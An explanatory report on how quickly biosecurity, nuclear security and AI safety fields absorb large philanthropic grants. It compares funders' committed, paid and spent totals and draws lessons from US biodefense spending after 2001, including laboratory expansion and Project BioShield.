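# How quickly biosecurity, nuclear security and AI safety absorbed large philanthropic commitments

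## What it means for a field to absorb money

A field absorbs money by turning it into staff, equipment, output and, eventually, results. This takes time because an organization that receives a large grant has to advertise jobs, choose among applicants, train new staff and find them useful work. Aid agencies have long worried about how much money a recipient country can spend well in a year, and donors to small research and policy fields now face a similar question. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that this one funder expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, nearly three times its 2025 figure. Biosecurity and nuclear security have also gained large commitments, which nuclear security later lost.

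Biosecurity is work to prevent disease outbreaks and limit the harm from those that occur. Governments pay for most of it, and most of the money goes to vaccines, disease surveillance and research on how pathogens cause illness. A much smaller group of university centers, such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and nonprofits, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative and SecureBio, focuses on global catastrophic biological risks, meaning pandemics far worse than those on record, perhaps from engineered pathogens. They work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, better protective equipment and far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light for disinfecting indoor air. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a rough estimate whose author spent at most 40 hours on it under contract to the funder Open Philanthropy, lists the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation as the largest private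 funders of the broad field. About 4% of private giving goes to catastrophic risks. The author believes that over 80% of that share comes from funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and chiefly from Open Philanthropy. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) includes Sentinel Bio, a newer philanthropic fund for pandemic risks.

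Nuclear security, as private funders use the term, covers efforts to prevent the use and spread of nuclear weapons. Governments hold the weapons and negotiate the treaties, so private money pays for people outside government who work on these issues. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* supports applied research that officials can use when politics allows, unofficial dialogues between rival powers, and training for future government experts. Most of the employers are think tanks, university centers and independent nongovernmental organizations. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) described a field that had changed little since the 1980s and had only a handful of funders. The MacArthur Foundation and Carnegie Corporation of New York were the two largest until MacArthur ended its program. In *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear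 Dangers Announced* (2025), Carnegie called itself the field's largest private funder. The consortium also includes Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens.

AI safety is research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers study what happens inside models, test them for dangerous abilities and look for training methods that produce reliable behavior. Others work on law, standards and the security of AI companies. AI companies, universities, governments and nonprofits all employ many of these people. The nonprofits are mostly small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists several groups of five people or fewer, compared with 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving is the largest private funder, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy also give substantial sums.

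Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced the new name, it said it wanted to work for more donors and was opening its program areas to them as funds (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Good Ventures give over $4 billion.

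### From promise to result

Money can pass through six stages. A funder commits a sum, often for several years, and then disburses it (pays it out), usually in installments. The recipient may hold the money for some time before spending it. Some of the spending hires staff, whom analysts count in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among part-timers. The staff produce output, such as papers, software, briefings or trained students. That output may change an outcome, such as the rules under which companies sell synthetic DNA. Some grants skip a stage, as when computing time raises a research group's output without adding staff.

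A field can receive money on schedule but spend it slowly, and it can add staff and output without changing outcomes. Suppose a small field consists of one institute, which has ten staff and spends $2 million a year. A funder commits a further $6 million over three years and pays $2 million at the start of each year. The institute keeps its old income and spends $0.8 million of the new money in the first year and $1.6 million in the second, which leaves $1.6 million in the bank. It hires four full-time people, who start in months 5, 9, 14 and 20. By the end of the second year it publishes twice as many reports on DNA screening as before, but no government or DNA company has changed its practices.

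Four measures describe such a record.

| Measure | Formula | The invented institute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Share spent after a given time | money spent by that date ÷ money committed | $2.4M ÷ $6M = 40% |
| Lag from award to hire | start date of a new employee − date of the award (median of all hires) | 11.5 months |
| Cost per added FTE | rise in yearly spending ÷ rise in FTE | $1.6M ÷ 4 = $400,000 |
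| Staff elasticity | percentage growth in staff ÷ percentage growth in money | 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5 |

Staff elasticity and cost per added FTE measure the same thing when both use yearly spending. If S is staff, M is yearly spending and Δ is the rise in each, elasticity is (ΔS/S) ÷ (ΔM/M). This rearranges to (M/S) ÷ (ΔM/ΔS), the old average cost of an FTE divided by the cost of an added one. The institute used to spend $200,000 per FTE and now spends $400,000 for each extra one, so its elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity below 1 means that an added FTE costs more than the old average, which may reflect waste or policy. Coefficient Giving, for example, encourages its grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for top talent, and both will lower elasticity.

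The elasticity also depends heavily on which money an analyst counts. If an analyst treats the whole $6 million commitment as the first year's income, money grows by 300% and the same four hires give an elasticity of 0.13. In AI safety, an analyst can also make the opposite error. AI companies hire safety staff with their own revenue, so counting those staff but only philanthropic money makes grants look more productive than they were.

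The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria uses a more detailed set of ratios for the share spent. They include disbursement to budget, expenditure to disbursement, and expenditure to budget (Hakizinka, 2018, *Global Fund African Constituencies meeting in Ethiopia focuses on absorptive capacity*). The third ratio is the product of the first two. If the commitment is treated as the budget, the institute's ratio of expenditure to budget is 67% × 60% = 40%. The first two ratios help distinguish late payment by the funder from late spending by the recipient.

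Outsiders often see only what a funder has paid to recipients. Because the Global Fund does not publish expenditure, Aidspan's *Global Fund disbursed 92% of available funding to sampled grants* used these payments to estimate spending. It warned that the estimate is usually too high because it includes cash still in recipients' accounts. Aidspan also found that the share spent is usually lowest in a grant's first year, when activities start late, and often recovers by the last, so a low figure after twelve months is weak evidence of trouble. A high figure at the end can also mislead if the grant period has been extended. In Devex's *How the Global Fund helped countries spend its grants faster*, the Fund's executive director, Peter Sands, described such extensions as the classic way in which countries "fudge the figures".

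### Five possible limits on the pace

Money may move slowly because of the people who do the work, their managers, the grantmakers, the funder's own standard for grants, or events outside the field. An observer should be able to tell these causes apart.

When a field is short of qualified people, its jobs are hard to fill. An organization has the money for a position and a manager to supervise it, but few applicants could do the work. If it raises the salary, it hires someone from another organization in the field, and the field's headcount doesn't change. Persbo and Seyle (2025) report in *Reclaiming Relevance* that few new people have been entering nuclear arms control. But funding for arms control was shrinking over the same period, so the lack of money may have caused the lack of recruits.

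Organizations that are short of managers and mentors turn away capable junior applicants or take only those who need no supervision. MATS Research, which runs a training program for AI safety researchers, heard this repeatedly when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. However much money an organization has, a senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before quality falls. MATS also heard that some larger organizations had the capacity to grow but could not get internal approval for more posts. MATS chose whom to interview, and the interviews produced impressions rather than counts.

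When a funder has too few people choosing grants, sound proposals wait even though money is available. Approvals rise once the funder hires more grantmakers (the people who find, investigate and recommend grants) or shortens their procedures. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact. After cutting steps from its process, it approved a first $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. One quick grant to a Fields medalist is little evidence of how quickly it approves ordinary applicants, and faster approvals could equally result from a funder becoming less selective.

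That choosiness is the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. When a funder has money and has examined the proposals but still declines them or saves the money, the bar is probably what limits its grantmaking. In 2021, GiveWell held back $110 million of the at least $500 million it expected to raise that year, to wait for uses that would do more good than cash transfers to the poor (Beasley, 2021, *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later*). Outsiders have difficulty telling a high bar from a shortage of grantmakers. After its biosecurity call closed in May 2026, Coefficient Giving invited further ideas by email but warned that it would have a high bar for considering them and would not answer every one (*Request for proposals*, 2026). An applicant who hears nothing cannot know whether the idea fell below the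 bar or nobody had time to consider it.

An election, a war or the end of a negotiation can slow many organizations at once, whether or not they are well run. *Absorptive capacity and disbursements by the Global Fund* examined payments from 2003 to 2005 and found that politically stable countries used their grants at a higher rate. The size of the grant and the delay between signature and first payment also had significant effects. More surprisingly, poorer countries tended to use their grants at a higher rate than richer ones, as did countries whose health systems were weak for their income. This is evidence that weak institutions don't always absorb money slowly, though the study measured payments, not health outcomes. In nuclear policy, politics can also keep finished work from being used. An institute may hire and publish on schedule while no government is negotiating anything to which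 its work applies.

Sometimes a field is limited simply by a lack of money. The nuclear consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications and led to 12 grants worth $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy says the promising proposals in that round totaled over $68 million, so the awards covered about 8% of that amount. The field still might not have been able to use all $68 million. Applicants may have counted on hiring the same few specialists, and in 2022 Toma still listed nuclear organizations' ability to absorb a large influx of money as an open question.

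### Room for more funding and cost-effectiveness

Absorption is closely related to what charity evaluators call room for more funding, the extra money that an organization or field could use now at an acceptable level of value. Pablo's *Room for more funding* defines the term as a measure of the capacity to absorb additional donations. This measure is a forecast. GiveWell (2019), for example, calculated a charity's funding gap by taking the total that the charity believed it could use effectively and subtracting what GiveWell expected regular donors to give. Absorption is what actually happens after the money arrives, which may differ from the forecast.

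Unlike absorption, room for more funding also depends on the funder's bar. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households and can grow a long way by adding more of them, but GiveWell left it out of its estimate of room for more funding because it had set its bar above GiveDirectly's estimated cost-effectiveness. Max Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2017 that the value of extra money generally declines smoothly as an organization receives more. If so, room does not run out at a fixed sum. A funder that raises its bar reduces the room even if the recipient organization has not changed.

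Fast absorption can lower cost-effectiveness, the result obtained per dollar. Toward the end of 2017, countries and Global Fund staff who wanted to raise the share of money spent moved funds from strengthening health systems to medical supplies, which take less time to buy. Participants at the meeting that Hakizinka reported feared that some of the stock would expire or spoil in storage in countries with weak supply chains. The share spent can also fall for a good reason. Devex noted that when the Fund negotiated lower drug prices, projects had money left over and so spent a smaller share.

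Evaluators in global health can count deaths or infections. Work against engineered pandemics, nuclear war or an AI catastrophe concerns events that may never occur, and nobody can directly observe how much a grant has changed their probability. Coefficient Giving therefore finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful for these risks and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking proposals against one another.

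## How funding totals count money committed, paid and spent

Funders of AI safety mostly publish what they have committed, not what their grantees have spent. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit at least $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Twelve months like August would total $4.2 billion, so one month's commitments are a poor guide to the annual rate. Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately.

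Other counts of Coefficient Giving's grants give different sums. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a small online grantmaking platform, lists $409 million for 2025; it was last updated on November 1, 2026. The gap is much wider for 2024. With two months of that year left, Coefficient Giving's public database held only $28 million of technical AI safety grants, a sixth of what the funder now reports.

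### Why the totals differ

Part of the 2024 gap exists because the two totals cover different grants. The $28 million left out policy grants. It also left out much of the money for training and recruiting technical researchers, because a separate program for catastrophic risks made those grants. Coefficient Giving's $168 million includes field-building and security.

For 2025, Manifund added up the grants on the public lists of two Coefficient Giving funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the GCR Opportunities Fund, whose name refers to global catastrophic risks in general, listed 43 worth $85.0 million. This count probably includes some work outside Coefficient Giving's own series and misses grants that the funder has not published. Manifund's total and the total in that series are within 17% of each other, but that may be partly luck, since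 one error raises Manifund's count and the other lowers it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, raises the same problem. Manifund lists $35 million for it in 2025, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies only 86% of its grants by value, or about $29 million, as AI funding. The percentage is approximate because the classification is based on a brief look at the websites of 89 organizations.

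Unpublished grants affect the funding total more in 2026. Manifund could not find three large awards in Coefficient Giving's database: $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit that researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend); over $70 million for Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems; and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Together they come to at least $240 million, which would roughly double the $240.6 million total of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's public list for 2026.

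Some grants appear in databases months late, so a count made during the year can be badly misleading. Manifund found that the 2026 total in the database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects until it closed in August 2026, rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks after the fund's managers added seven grants from the first quarter. Over the fund's whole life, the database is missing about 123 grants and $4.9 million, or 14% of the money on the fund's own payout chart. In late 2025, a commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) thought Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks, based on a rough guess from another online discussion.

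A total for a past year can still change. The total Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 grants from the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million during two weeks in September 2026. Manifund thinks the funder had changed the dates or categories of some grants. Grantmaking cycles can also run past the calendar year, which is a smaller complication. In Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, the largest grant in the "2025" cycle, $200,000 to the research group Forethought, dates from February 2026.

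The date of an award also differs from the date of payment. Open Philanthropy described its database as a list of grants and investments it had "recommended". The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, not cash paid. Some recommended grants are never paid. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation to one researcher because of his public statements, after paying him an earlier, quicker grant.

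Adding funders' totals together can count the same money twice if one funder gives to another. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and now makes grants itself. Pooled funds carry the same risk. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced that total support for its Alignment Project had reached £27 million, including contributions from other funders such as OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* grant of $7.5 million. Adding those contributions to the £27 million would count them twice.

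Announcements by recipients overlap with funders' totals in the same way. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports over $30 million of commitments to FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, and names five principal supporters. Open Philanthropy awarded $28.675 million of that in a single three-year grant in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which reproduces the funder's grant description.

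### What the other funders give

Manifund's sums for the other funders mix completed grants with recommendations, targets and extrapolations. The table marks Manifund's own estimates "est."

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M est. | Grants in preparation and the foundation's wider plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Its own target, on a hiring page it has since removed |
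| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own upper limit, for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100M | Its own target; it had raised over $60M by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Money it expects to distribute from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M est. | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
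| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M est. | Calls for proposals with no published total |
| BlueDot Impact | Under $0.01M | $11M est. | Ten months of grants, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No annual figure | $10M est. | €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M est. | Ten months of donations, extended to a full year |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2M | $4M | Money left when the old fund closed |

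The 2025 column comes to about $157 million without Coefficient Giving. Including it brings the 2025 total to roughly $510 million using Coefficient Giving's own figure, or $570 million using Manifund's. The 2026 total is about $1.85 billion, a little over half of it from Coefficient Giving. The totals for both years leave out safety research that AI companies pay for themselves, most government money and several smaller funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.08 million in grants in 2025. Manifund also excludes Nvidia's five-year commitment of computing time, which Nvidia values at $250 million, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

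Manifund says overlap between funders shouldn't change the overall picture much, and the cases it identifies support this. Even if Coefficient Giving's money paid for every BlueDot grant, those cases would add up to around $17 million, or 1% of the 2026 total. But a list of funds doesn't show which ones share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is also funding $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round and contributing to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that lets several donors draw on the same evaluators.

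The expected sums for 2026 are less reliable than those for 2025, because several forecasts have already been far off. SFF estimated that its main round would distribute $14 million to $28 million, and then recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons' first estimate, $15 million to $25 million, was also too low. The estimate for Longview was revised down. The earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) projected $354 million for 2026 by doubling the half-year increase in the running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million. The later edition uses Longview's own target of $200 million.

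This uncertainty remains even in a bigger database. Manifund's Trace tracks $3.5 billion of funding from over 800 funders, with grants dating back to 2007. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders that do not report are guesses. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent grants, Trace lists $25 million in 2026, while the bulletin lists $40 million.

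### Spreading an award over its term

A commitment that covers several years says little about spending in the year of the award. The usual correction is to assume that the recipient spends at an even rate:

spending in a given year = award × (months of the term that fall in that year ÷ months in the whole term)

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced two large renewals: $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood. It did not state start dates. If both terms began on October 1, 2026, and Redwood received exactly $70 million, the awards would be spread as follows.

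| | Committed in 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $68M | $5.7M | $22.7M | $22.7M | $17.0M |
| Redwood Research | $70M | $8.8M | $35.0M | $26.3M | none |
| Both | $138M | $14.4M | $57.7M | $48.9M | $17.0M |

The two awards add $138 million to commitments in 2026, nearly ten times the roughly $14 million they add to spending. If their terms had begun on January 1, they would add $57.7 million to spending that year, about 42% of the amount committed. These estimates spread spending evenly over each term, but actual spending in the first months will probably be lower.

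Spending in 2026 also includes money committed in earlier years. FAR.AI's September 2025 award is a 2025 commitment, but under the same method about $9.6 million of it counts as 2026 spending. A full estimate of a year's spending therefore has to include that year's share of every award still running.

Coefficient Giving hasn't published the terms of all its AI safety grants, and the length of those grants affects how much recipients spend each year. If every grant lasted three years and recipients spent equal amounts each year, starting in the year of the award, they would spend ($168 million + $351 million + $1 billion) ÷ 3, or $506 million, in 2026. That is about half of what the funder expects to commit that year. With two-year grants, they would spend $676 million. If commitments then stayed at $1 billion a year, spending under the three-year assumption would reach $1 billion in 2028.

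Commitments can far exceed spending just because they are growing, even when every grantee spends on schedule. A low ratio of spending to commitments in 2026 would therefore not by itself show that the field had trouble absorbing the money. When commitments fall, spending exceeds new commitments because grantees are still spending older awards.

Spreading a grant evenly over its term requires knowing the term, and nobody has published one for the largest AI safety grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The annual figure could be $80 million if the full grant lasted two years, or $21.6 million if only the base were paid and it lasted five. Any estimate would therefore depend mostly on the term the analyst assumed.

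Past budgets can't settle the matter either, because Resolution was about a month old when Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant on July 10. The base also includes a small sum that Resolution plans to pass on to other researchers and to services the field shares. Resolution will pay out that sum before anyone spends it on research. Coefficient Giving does not say whether its 2026 total includes the conditional $52 million, some of which it may never pay.

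### What tax filings show

American charities report their revenue and expenses each year on a tax form called Form 990. Expenses roughly match what a charity has spent. Revenue is closer to what donors have committed, because a charity that uses accrual accounting normally records all of an unconditional multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. It records a conditional sum, such as Resolution's $52 million, only once it has met the conditions.

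Redwood's filings show that an organization's revenue can nearly match its spending in one year and fall far below it in another. Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, which summarizes the 2022 filing, lists revenue of $12.0 million and spending of $12.8 million. For 2024, ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists revenue of about $22,000 and spending of $2.92 million. At the end of that year, Redwood still held $6.56 million in assets and owed almost nothing.

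Redwood paid for nearly all its work in 2024 with money from earlier years. The year-end figures imply that it began 2024 with about $9.4 million. The money left at the end of the year would have covered another two years at the same rate of spending. A count of new revenue alone would suggest that Redwood had almost no funding in 2024, though it spent close to $3 million that year. The filings don't identify which grants made up the balance, so they can't show how long any particular grant took to spend.

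Spread evenly over two years, Redwood's new $70 million grant comes to $35 million a year, about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024 and nearly three times what it spent in 2022. Redwood may have grown in 2025, and computing may take a large share of the money. Epoch's increase is smaller but still steep. Coefficient Giving says the $68 million is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years. Its support therefore averaged less than $8.5 million a year before, compared with $22.7 million now.

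Neither grant has run long enough for these averages to be checked against a filing. A charity whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file, and it can extend the deadline to November. Redwood's spending for 2027, the first full year of the new grant, may not be public until late 2028, when the two-year term will be over or nearly over.

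## United States biodefense spending after 2001

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. Over the next decade the United States government spent tens of billions of dollars preparing for a biological attack, far more than philanthropists have given to biosecurity, nuclear security or AI safety. Even in the years with smaller budgets, it allotted about three times the $1.85 billion that the main funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026. The program is a useful precedent because budget analysts and congressional auditors publicly tracked the spending, which rarely happens with foundation grants.

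### The budget

Analysts at the Center for Health Security, now at Johns Hopkins University, published annual totals of the federal budget for civilian biodefense in the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) put the total for fiscal years 2001 to 2013 at $72.1 billion. The table gives the paper's figures for all civilian biodefense, for Project BioShield (a fund for buying medicines) and for biodefense research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

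| Fiscal year | All civilian biodefense | Of which Project BioShield | NIAID biodefense research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–05 combined | $24.4B | $3.4B | $4.1B |
| 2006 | $5.8B | none | $1.6B |
| 2007 | $5.5B | none | $1.6B |
| 2008 | $5.5B | none | $1.6B |
| 2009 | $8.2B | $2.2B | $1.7B |
| 2010 | $5.7B | none | $1.3B |
| 2011 | $5.7B | none | $1.3B |
| 2012 | $5.6B | none | $1.3B |
| 2013 (estimate) | $5.9B | none | $1.3B |

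Fiscal 2001 began in October 2000 and was almost over when the anthrax letters arrived. Sell and Watson combine that year with the next four, so their figures don't show how sharply spending rose at first. Figures for the Agriculture Department, a small spender, suggest a steep rise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put the department's funding for bioweapons prevention and defense at $7 million in 2001, $42 million in 2002 and $204 million in 2003. NIAID's biodefense budget averaged $823 million a year over the first five years, then stayed above $1.6 billion a year for the next four. Excluding BioShield, total spending hardly grew after 2006, staying between $5.5 billion and $6.0 billion a year through 2013.

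These totals depend on what counts as biodefense. Sell and Watson counted $78.8 billion through the 2014 budget request, but only $13.9 billion went to programs solely for biodefense. The rest went to programs that also served other purposes, such as hospital preparedness and basic research on infectious disease, some of which the government might have funded anyway. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation included more military spending and counted about $48 billion for 2001 to 2008, compared with Sell and Watson's $41 billion for the same years.

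The $72.1 billion total also seems to count some money twice, as totals for philanthropic funders can. It includes both the $2.2 billion for BioShield in 2009 and the yearly budgets of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies develop medicines. But Congress funded BARDA by moving money out of BioShield. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, a briefing for members of Congress, lists transfers to BARDA that add up to $1.825 billion. That is about 2.5% of the total, so counting it twice makes little difference.

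### Research grants

Research money moved quickly, probably because NIAID already had staff and procedures for awarding grants. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, NIAID's ten-year review, counts at least 60 major biodefense initiatives that the institute funded in fiscal years 2002 to 2004, including eight regional research centers. NIAID also began a program to develop a new anthrax vaccine in 2002 and had signed contracts with two companies by the end of 2003. By the time of the review, scientists had sequenced the genomes of all the agents thought to pose the most severe threats and developed new animal models for testing drugs.

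These were early outputs. A sequenced genome is several steps from a licensed drug, and a count of initiatives doesn't show how many of the scientists were new to the field.

Some microbiologists thought the money was going to the wrong work. Miller, in *Bioterrorism Research*, reported fears that the government would squander it. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Miller he had been upset by the focus on bioterrorism. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, director of the National Institutes of Health, NIAID's parent agency. They pointed to a steep rise in grants for a handful of possible weapons agents and a fall in grants for other bacteria, and argued that the priority on biodefense was drawing research away from microbes that mattered more to public health. Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, disputed that biodefense had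 little value for public health and replied that Congress had provided the biodefense money on top of the institute's other funds.

Both sides may have been right. Congress can double a research budget in a year, but training a microbiologist takes much longer, so new money for anthrax can draw scientists away from other bacteria even when nobody cuts the budget for those bacteria. Sell and Watson's classification partly supports the institute. They put NIAID's program among those with wider benefits because it also paid for basic research on how microbes cause disease and how the immune system responds. Their classification doesn't show whether the same scientists would have learned more by choosing their own subjects.

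### Laboratories

Much of this research needed special laboratories, and the wait for them depended on the type. Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) laboratories are for agents that can spread through the air and kill, such as the anthrax bacterium. Level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories are for exotic agents with a high risk of fatal disease, such as Ebola virus.

State public health laboratories expanded early. They had 69 biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) laboratories in 2001, 71 in 2002 and 139 in 2003, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. By March 2009 every state had at least one, whereas in 1998 only 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had one.

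Across all sectors, the number of BSL-3 laboratories on the register of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The register covers laboratories that hold "select agents", a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The number of university laboratories nearly quadrupled, from 120 to 474. Some of the growth may be due to new registration rules, which took effect in April 2005, the year with the largest increase. An institution could also count either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory.

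The number of laboratories, including those on the Agriculture Department's separate register, rose by 133%, from 705 in 2004 to 1,643 in 2008. The number of people with clearance to handle select agents rose by 24%, from 8,335 to 10,365, so the number of cleared people per laboratory fell from about 12 to 6. The ratio is rough, because a person can hold clearance without working full-time in a laboratory, but it suggests that the country added laboratories faster than staff to work in them.

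Other laboratories were not on any register. CDC officials told GAO that many owners built to BSL-3 standards anticipating future work, but planned to run the rooms at BSL-2 for some time. Nobody knew how many such laboratories there were. GAO noted that the government could use unregistered BSL-3 laboratories if it needed more capacity, so they weren't necessarily a waste.

BSL-4 laboratories took longest. The country had five before the 2001 attacks. By June 2009, nearly eight years later, two more had opened and another seven were still in planning, construction or commissioning. Two of those seven were at universities, Boston University and the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston. NIAID had funded both by September 2004, but neither was operating more than four and a half years later. Boston University had no other BSL-4 laboratory to use in the meantime, though Galveston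 had an older one.

NIAID's regional BSL-3 laboratories also ran late. The institute had funded nine by September 2004 and later raised the number to 13. Only six were operating when GAO reported in 2009, so at least three of the original nine had not yet opened.

GAO's main criticism was that nobody had planned the expansion as a whole. Several agencies paid for laboratories over several budget cycles, and each judged its own needs. GAO considered this understandable in an emergency, but more than seven years later it still couldn't find any government-wide estimate of how many laboratories the country needed or where they should be. No agency was responsible for counting them all or adding up the risks of accidents and insider misuse, so the government couldn't tell whether it had too few laboratories or too many.

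A high rate of spending was not a sign of success here, because each new laboratory added some danger. GAO found that accidents were rare but did happen, mostly through human error or the failure of equipment and procedures. It recommended that the National Security Advisor put one body in charge of assessing the need for these laboratories. A later GAO report, released after safety lapses at CDC laboratories, found that still no federal body was responsible, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

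The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Avoiding the Plague* similarly concluded that, across biodefense as a whole, the rapid spending increases right after the attacks probably came with a good deal of waste and inefficiency, and that the government could fill some of the remaining gaps by moving money between programs.

### Project BioShield

Drug companies expect little profit from medicines for attacks that may never happen, so Congress created Project BioShield in July 2004 to give them a guaranteed buyer. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could agree to buy a product up to eight years before it was ready, a limit Congress later raised to ten. HHS could pay up to half of a contract's value as the company met development milestones, and it paid the rest only on delivery.

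Congress had set aside $5.593 billion for ten years of purchases. HHS could commit $3.418 billion of this in fiscal years 2004 to 2008, including at most $890 million in 2004 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The rest became available in 2009. Over the ten years, HHS used less than 60% of the fund for its original purpose.

| Use of the fund, fiscal years 2004–13 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
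| HHS committed it to buying medicines and vaccines | $3,309M | 59% |
| Congress moved it to BARDA for drug development | $1,825M | 33% |
| Congress moved it to NIAID for basic research | $304M | 5% |
| Congress moved it to pandemic flu preparedness | $137M | 2% |
| Congress canceled it | $25M | under 1% |

HHS committed an average of $330 million a year, compared with the $560 million that Congress had expected. The pace was also uneven. The Congressional Research Service gives the dates of the awards, and Sell and Watson give the value of most of them. Together, these imply that HHS had committed about $1.97 billion by the end of September 2007, excluding one canceled contract. It committed only about $830 million more over the next six years, then roughly $510 million in September 2013, the last month before the appropriation expired.

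Countries that receive Global Fund grants also tend to catch up on spending late in the grant. A deadline can push officials to commit money in a hurry, but the dates alone don't prove that this happened here. Drugs become ready for purchase at irregular intervals, and five products may have reached that point in the same year by chance.

The gaps between BioShield contracts also make the government look less active than it was. HHS signed none between September 2007 and July 2009, but in September 2008 it announced a $404.7 million order for 14.5 million doses of anthrax vaccine, which it paid for from CDC's budget.

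BioShield spent slowly in large part because few products were ready to buy. It paid for the last stage of a long process and NIAID paid for basic research at the start, but for years there was much less money for the expensive development work in between. Congress created BARDA in 2006 to fill that gap, and a third of the BioShield fund eventually went to BARDA. Moving the money was probably better than leaving it in an account for products that did not exist, but Congress could have avoided some of the delay by paying for development from the beginning.

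#### The VaxGen contract

HHS signed BioShield's first and largest contract in November 2004, less than four months after Congress passed the law. It agreed to pay VaxGen, a small biotechnology company in California, about $878 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The existing vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months, and NIAID wanted a replacement that needed no more than three. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years.

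VaxGen postponed delivery several times. It then missed a December 18, 2006, deadline to begin a Phase 2 trial, the middle stage of human testing, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers concerned over slow pace of anthrax vaccine acquisition* (2007). HHS canceled the contract that month.

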